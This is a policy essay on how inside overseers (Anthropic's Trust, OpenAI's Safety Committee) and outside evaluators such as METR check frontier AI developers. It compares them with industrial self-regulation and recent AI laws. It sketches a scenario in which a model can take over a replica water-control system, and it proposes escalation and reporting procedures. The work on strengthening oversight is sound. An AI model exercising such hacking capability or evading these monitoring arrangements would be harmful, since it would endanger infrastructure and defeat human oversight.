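People often say that inside overseers have power but can't speak freely, and that the reverse is true of outside evaluators. Zico Kolter is an example of the first, since he declined to tell O'Brien whether the Committee had ever halted a release. METR is an example of the second. After its November report, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic did not have to respond, though McCandlish said the company would soon publish its own account of where it stood against the policy.

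Insiders can criticise their own firms in public. Christiano criticised the whole industry, including OpenAI, in the post announcing his seat on the Committee. Outsiders are often less free than they look. SecureBio needs permission to publish. METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report depended on a checklist of assumptions, but METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to it.

The Oversight Board has power and speaks candidly, but only within a narrow field. Anthropic's trustees may have little power over a particular launch and may show little candour about it. When outsiders find a flaw that is easy to fix, the developer usually fixes it, as OpenAI's repairs show. Nobody has yet seen what a developer does when acting on an embedded evaluator's finding would mean giving up a launch.

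METR's experience suggests that candour depends more on the contract than on whether the overseer is inside or outside the company. In the summer, METR could not reveal that OpenAI had redacted its findings. By November, under a different agreement, it could tell readers that Anthropic had removed most of the important evidence. Inside overseers could also have a written right to publish, but both companies have chosen not to give them one.

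### Joining the two

Evaluators could report to the overseers as well as to management. This would solve much of the redaction problem, because developers redact reports to keep secrets from rivals, and trustees and Committee members already have to keep those secrets. The Committee could have read all 61 pages of the summer report on OpenAI's monitoring and asked for proof that the repairs worked. Some employees might be less open with an evaluator who reports to the board, but evaluators could reduce that risk by leaving out names unless an overseer needs them.

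Overseers could also commission the evaluations, as audit committees hire auditors. They would choose the evaluator, set the questions and decide whether to renew the contract, and management could not end it without their consent. OpenAI's Committee might then have asked METR for the study of internal incidents that the November agreements left out. The OpenAI Foundation has the money to pay for evaluations. Anthropic's trustees could ask the company for the money under their right to request resources, but a fixed budget would be safer.

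But a passive overseer would probably choose a passive evaluator. Evaluators therefore need to keep their right to publish even when they work for the overseers, and a government institute should be able to repeat a sample of their tests. The repeated measurements in Gujarat served a similar purpose.

A duty to publish disagreements would help most when the evaluator and the company read the same evidence differently. If METR thinks a model may have crossed a threshold and Anthropic thinks it hasn't, the Trust could have 30 days to say which view it accepts and why, leaving out any secret evidence. This would press the trustees to take a position, whereas at present they can stay silent. It might also tempt evaluators to soften a finding to avoid a public quarrel, so the overseers should see the first draft as well as the final one.

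### A dangerous result a week before launch

Suppose that a week before a model's planned release, the developer's staff find that it can take over a replica of a water company's control system in four out of ten attempts. A proper fix would take three weeks. The product managers want to launch on time and limit the model to approved customers until the fix is ready.

If the trustees of Anthropic's Trust must approve the model's risk assessment, they can delay the launch by refusing. Otherwise they depend on someone telling them in time. If they hear on the Thursday before a Tuesday launch, they can ask their directors to seek a board meeting before then, and four directors voting together could stop the launch 4–3. With one of those four seats empty, the vote could only tie, which might not be enough, and five days is too short to replace a reluctant director.

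OpenAI's Committee has all the power it needs, because it can require the fix and hold the model back for three weeks. The danger is that managers, who briefed the Committee last week before the result existed, now treat four successes in ten as a minor update.

METR's team at Anthropic could see the result on the company's systems the same day and press the risk staff about it. The team can't stop the launch, but managers know that it may publish. How soon METR publishes varies a good deal. It published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic released the model, but its review of the risks from the July models came out nearly four months after the date it assessed.

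**OpenAI's assessors.** None of the four agreements is about hacking ability. An assessor who heard about the result from an engineer could publish it only if OpenAI confirmed it or independent evidence supported it.

If **a government institute** already has the model, it might reproduce the result in two or three days and tell the developer. It could also warn water companies through the security services, which nobody else here is well placed to do, but the developer could still launch.

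**Accenture.** A paid auditor would report the result to Anthropic, whose managers already know about it.

A body like the Oversight Board would review a decision after the company had made it. That works for a post that Meta can restore, but it would come too late for a water company.

A combined arrangement could use the same seven days differently:

1. On Tuesday the evaluators send the result to the overseers and to management at the same time.
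2. On Wednesday the launch date lapses automatically, for up to 14 days, unless the overseers restore it.
3. By Friday a government institute has repeated the test and told the overseers whether it got a similar result.
4. Over the weekend the overseers question the managers and the evaluators together. They ask how the company would check approved customers and what would happen if one of them lost a password.
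5. On Monday they either allow a limited launch or require the full fix, and record their reasons.
6. Within 30 days they publish the decision and any objection from the evaluators, without describing the attack.

The automatic delay matters most because it gives the overseers time without their having to persuade anyone first. It would sometimes hold back a harmless model. If a developer made ten launches a year and two set off false alarms, the delays would total at most four weeks. Managers might respond by postponing the tests most likely to raise an alarm until after the launch, so the overseers would also have to decide which tests the company must finish before it sets a launch date.

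## Whether inside oversight supports or replaces regulation

A developer could adopt that combined arrangement voluntarily and drop it after the first expensive delay. A legal requirement would be much harder to drop. People who want binding rules for AI developers disagree about whether trustees and safety committees make such rules more or less likely.

### The two positions

At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Dario Amodei told governments that voluntary policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. The same argument applies to inside overseers. A company can set them up before a legislature agrees on rules, and lawmakers can later copy what worked. Overseers can question managers who are still choosing a launch date, whereas a government inspector usually sees the records afterwards. Once a law exists, the regulator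 also has a contact who knows the company but has no sales target.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who lost their seats on OpenAI's board when Altman returned, wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments should start making rules. Other critics think inside oversight can do harm, because voters and lawmakers who hear about a respected committee may assume somebody is already dealing with the problem. Companies have sometimes hoped for this effect. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, quote a technical director at the American trade association for home appliances, who thought the only way "to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government".

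Both sides could be right, because the same committee could show legislators what a good rule looks like and also make them less hurried to pass one.

### Voluntary programmes and the demand for law

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the second effect with experiments on three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, government officials, and activists reached through the Audubon Society, a bird conservation charity. The researchers described voluntary programmes in which firms limited their own environmental damage, and measured whether people still wanted the government to act. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter laws. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

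Surprisingly, activists and officials responded too, although they have the most practice at seeing through corporate promises. But these were survey answers about environmental problems, and in real politics opponents of a voluntary programme would also be attacking it. Two other experiments, by legal researchers, found that news of a change in corporate practice could raise support for a law requiring the same practice, depending on people's political views. This may be because the change alerts people to a problem they had not thought of as a matter for law. A person who hears about Anthropic's Trust might conclude that someone is overseeing the company, or that even its founders think it needs oversight.

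In a 2000 study in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, Maxwell and colleagues modelled when firms would use voluntary restraint to head off a law. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut. The public then decides whether to bear the cost of organising a campaign. If it does, both sides lobby and the government sets a limit.

As a simplified example, suppose a law would be worth $30 million to people living near some factories, and winning it would cost them $10 million, leaving them $20 million better off. If the firms voluntarily make cuts worth $21 million to those people, a campaign is no longer worthwhile. The neighbours get weaker protection than the law would have given them, but they avoid the cost of campaigning. The firms would have no reason to offer anything if campaigning were extremely expensive, and if it were very cheap, they might find a campaign too costly to prevent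 and stop trying.

Under the economists' conditions, everyone does at least as well as they would have after a political fight, although pollution may end up further from the ideal level. That is a good argument for voluntary restraint, but it fits AI poorly. In the model, the firms' cuts are binding, for instance because a firm has already built cleaner machinery. Anthropic's promise to pause was not binding, and the company withdrew it in February 2026. The public in the model can also see how much the firms have cut, whereas outsiders can't see most of what the Trust or the Committee does. People might therefore give up a law for a safeguard that they can't inspect and the company can later remove.

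The study also reports that American releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no rule limited them. Releases were lower in states where a larger share of people belonged to conservation groups. The economists took higher membership as a sign that regulation was more likely. If firms restrain themselves because they fear regulation, an inside overseer that removes the fear also removes much of the company's reason to keep that overseer strong.

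Those cuts were not purely voluntary, because federal law had required factories to disclose their toxic releases since 1987. Maxwell and colleagues cautiously suggested that the disclosures had made further regulation more likely in most states. No comparable law requires AI developers to disclose how often their overseers asked for a delay and got one.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) adds time to this kind of model and finds that self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but leads to delay. A few years' delay in limiting an ordinary pollutant means a few more years of pollution, but the same delay could do far more harm with a technology whose worst accidents might be irreversible.

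### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide subsidiary's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme of six codes on subjects such as emissions, transport and emergency plans. Members of the main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had to take part.

King and Lenox (2000) used compulsory pollution reports to check whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, worked. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme covered 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each facility's releases by toxicity and compared them with what its size and branch of the industry would predict. Members did not improve faster than other chemical firms, and the evidence suggested that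 they improved more slowly.

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. The association relied on embarrassing members, mostly at its own meetings. A firm could join, adopt the codes on paper and look the same from outside as a firm that had spent heavily on them. According to a 1990 account cited by Maxwell and colleagues, Union Carbide used its membership to justify refusing stricter environmental practices. *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, also found that members had an incentive to leave the effort to others.

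The programme did better on accidents than on pollution. The economists Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated in 2013 that it cut accidents at members' plants by about 69%, or three accidents a year for every 100 plants. In a companion paper, they estimated that it raised members' toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants. One likely reason is that an explosion damages the firm's own factory, while steady pollution mostly harms other people. Voluntary oversight at an AI developer may likewise work fairly well against failures that embarrass the company and less well against harms that fall on others.

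In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King later listed what successful self-regulation programmes have in common: pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation; clear and impartial checks, often by third parties; and a forum for making new rules. Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's Committee operate under some such pressure, but nobody outside the two companies routinely checks their work.

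### Enforced self-regulation

Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal for enforced self-regulation keeps the firm's knowledge and adds the sanctions that Responsible Care lacked. It works in five steps:

1. The law requires each firm to write safety rules that suit its own operations.
2. A public authority approves the rules or sends them back, after public interest groups have had a chance to comment.
3. The firm pays for its own independent compliance group, which inspects the work and reports breaches to management.
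4. If management overrules the group, its head must tell the authority.
5. The authority checks that the group is independent and strict, and prosecutes firms that ignore it. Breaking an approved rule is an offence even though the firm wrote it.

The compliance group is a kind of inside overseer. Unlike the Trust and the Committee, it must tell the authority when managers overrule it, under the fourth step. Managers know this, and because the group has no choice about reporting, they have less reason to treat a report as disloyalty.

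The expense of approving separate rules for each firm is less of a concern with frontier AI developers, because there are only a handful of them. A more serious objection is that officials may not understand a developer's rules well enough to spot a weak one. Regular contact with a few powerful firms could also make officials too friendly with them, which is the danger tripartism is meant to counter.

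Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) is the best evidence on whether firms keep promises to regulate themselves. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record.

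These results suggest that inspection and self-regulation work better together than as substitutes for each other. They also complicate the comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI, because Anthropic chose its Trust freely, while OpenAI made its commitments about the Committee under pressure from two attorneys general. The finding may not carry over from plants that emit fumes to AI laboratories, but if it does, OpenAI's promises need closer monitoring.

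Inside oversight can also fail when the law links it to a regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing employees certify parts of the company's aircraft on its behalf. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, congressional investigators obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. In it, 39% of respondents reported potential undue pressure. In 2020 Congress made it illegal for managers to interfere with these employees and gave the agency a say in choosing them. Overseers who report to an authority but depend on managers for their careers need both protections.

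### What the laws of 2025 and 2026 require

Lawmakers have mostly asked AI developers to describe their internal governance and let them decide what form it takes. The table covers two American state laws and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

| Rules | What they ask for inside the firm | Who receives reports | Largest fine |
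| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework that covers internal governance; an anonymous reporting channel that reaches directors | The state's emergency services office | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same kind of framework | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
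| EU code of practice, published in July 2025 | A board committee or another suitable independent body to oversee the gravest risks, with enough staff, money and information | The EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

The EU code comes closest to requiring an inside overseer, and a body like the Trust or the Committee could fill the role. But the developer decides who sits on the body, and developers can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did when it came out. California and New York require a developer to explain how it makes sure it follows its own framework, but a firm with no independent overseer could meet that requirement too.

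SB 53 uses part of enforced self-regulation. A large developer writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. But no official has to approve the text, so the developer has a reason to write it vaguely. The state can fine a company for breaking a promise to pause at a certain threshold, but it would have trouble fining one that promised only to consider pausing.

Developers can also weaken a framework after they publish it. If a developer weakened its SB 53 framework as Anthropic weakened its scaling policy in February 2026, it would only have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under enforced self-regulation, the authority would have to agree to the change first. Requiring this agreement is one answer to the question of what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit, which Frazier (2026) discussed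 with the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits, which could give overseers evidence that managers did not write.

The state laws do little to support the overseers themselves. SB 53's protection for safety staff probably doesn't cover Anthropic's trustees or the outside members of OpenAI's Committee, because they don't appear to be employees. Neither state requires them to tell the authorities when managers overrule them, or even clearly gives them the right to do so.

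### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments at length:

- Each company runs internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, and keeps them from breaking into technical systems.
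- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The last commitment would spread a form of inside oversight to companies that had nothing like the Trust or the Committee. It would also get auditors' reports to directors without management deciding what to pass on, an arrangement many boards lack. But none of the four commitments defines "independent", gives the committee a duty to the public or lets it halt a release, so a committee of ordinary directors who own shares could satisfy the wording.

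The commitment could even complicate oversight at OpenAI. If OpenAI set up a second committee on the commercial company's board, the auditors and the White House might deal mainly with that one, which would lack a public mandate comparable to that of the Foundation's Committee. OpenAI could avoid this by naming the existing Committee and sending it every report.

The companies also choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the auditor clause a giant loophole and asked who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells such assessments and could gain business from stricter rules, but the Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors supports her concern.

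US officials met the signatories on 3 December, more than two months after the signing, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day to review compliance. The dates make it possible to notice a missed step, but the White House set no penalty for missing one.

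For now, the administration has offered the accord in place of a federal law. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The law firm Crowell & Moring observed in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the White House had chosen a light approach while calls for regulation were growing. Still, the accord's text would make a reasonable first draft of a law, and its signers agreed that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

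The accord also resembles the case where Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect, because many of the leading American developers joined at once. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that it should give people more confidence in the technology. No comparable experiment on the accord appears to exist, so nobody knows whether it has reduced demand for a law. It has not stopped states from taking legal action, since California sued OpenAI less than two months later.

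### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

Anthropic has supported some binding rules and tried to soften others. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. Anthropic asked lawmakers to let the state enforce safety standards only after a harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should set such rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

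A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code or a similar agreement with the federal government. That would spare developers duplicate reporting, but it could also let a voluntary federal agreement displace a state law with fines. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state regulation of AI. His donations are personal, but he is one of the managers the Committee oversees.

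In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to review new models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies welcomed it as an important step. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions".

Critics see Anthropic's support for regulation as self-interested. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. Rules that require a published safety framework add little burden for Anthropic, because it already had one. But the main duties in these laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most of its smaller competitors are exempt from them. A better test of both companies is whether they support rules that would bind their own overseers, such as a duty to report to an official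 when managers overrule them. Neither company is known to have proposed such a rule.

Neither the Trust nor the Committee is known to have taken a public position on any bill. Managers do the lobbying, so legislators hear about inside oversight mainly from the people being overseen. The trustees or Committee members could testify about what their powers don't cover. Paul Christiano came close to this when he publicly warned about the industry as he joined OpenAI's board. If an overseer tells lawmakers that inside oversight is not enough, it is much harder for a company to use that overseer as an argument against a law.

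### What decides the outcome

Whether inside oversight supports regulation or replaces it probably depends most on whether a regulator can use what the overseers report. A duty to report achieves little if no official can act on the report, and Short and Toffel's results suggest that companies keep their promises when somebody inspects them regularly. No American agency currently has both the technical staff and the enforcement powers to act on such reports. The federal testing centre has technical staff but can't fine a developer, while California's attorney general can seek fines but has far fewer people who can judge a model evaluation. A law could let California send an overseer's report to the centre and ask for a technical opinion.

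Overseers also need legal duties, but these should be narrow. They might have to notify the authority within a few days if managers overrule them, withhold information they asked for or launch a model without their review. The law could punish them for hiding a dispute but not for honest misjudgements. A wider duty, such as personal liability for approving a model that later causes harm, would deter good candidates and encourage those who still serve to hire lawyers instead of engineers.

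A public record protects against the effect that Malhotra and colleagues measured. People who know only that a committee exists may assume it works, but a record showing that it asked for four delays and got one lets them judge for themselves. The record needs few details, as the toxic release reports showed. Federal policy has moved away from public disclosure. The White House kept the framework for its voluntary model reviews confidential, and *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which advocacy groups sent to Trump on 9 September, asked him to publish it. Officials who review models in secret can't easily show that a company's overseers missed something.

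Competition limits what both inside oversight and regulation can do. Boston 25 News reported that Sarah Kreps of Cornell asked whether American developers would rethink their safeguards as less restrictive Chinese models gained ground. A national law would stop American rivals, but not foreign ones, from gaining an advantage over a cautious developer by doing less on safety. This is a fair reason to set modest requirements at first, but a weak reason to oppose reporting duties, which would slow a launch very little.

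Congress could turn the accord into law and add a definition of independence, name the agency that receives the auditors' reports, and require each board committee to publish a yearly count of the problems it found and the fixes that managers refused. The companies have already promised to do most of the expensive work, so they would have trouble arguing that a law would cost too much. They could still argue that a law is unnecessary because the accord is working. To support that claim, they could publish the names of their auditors and committee members when the January deadline passes, along with a summary of the first reviews' findings.
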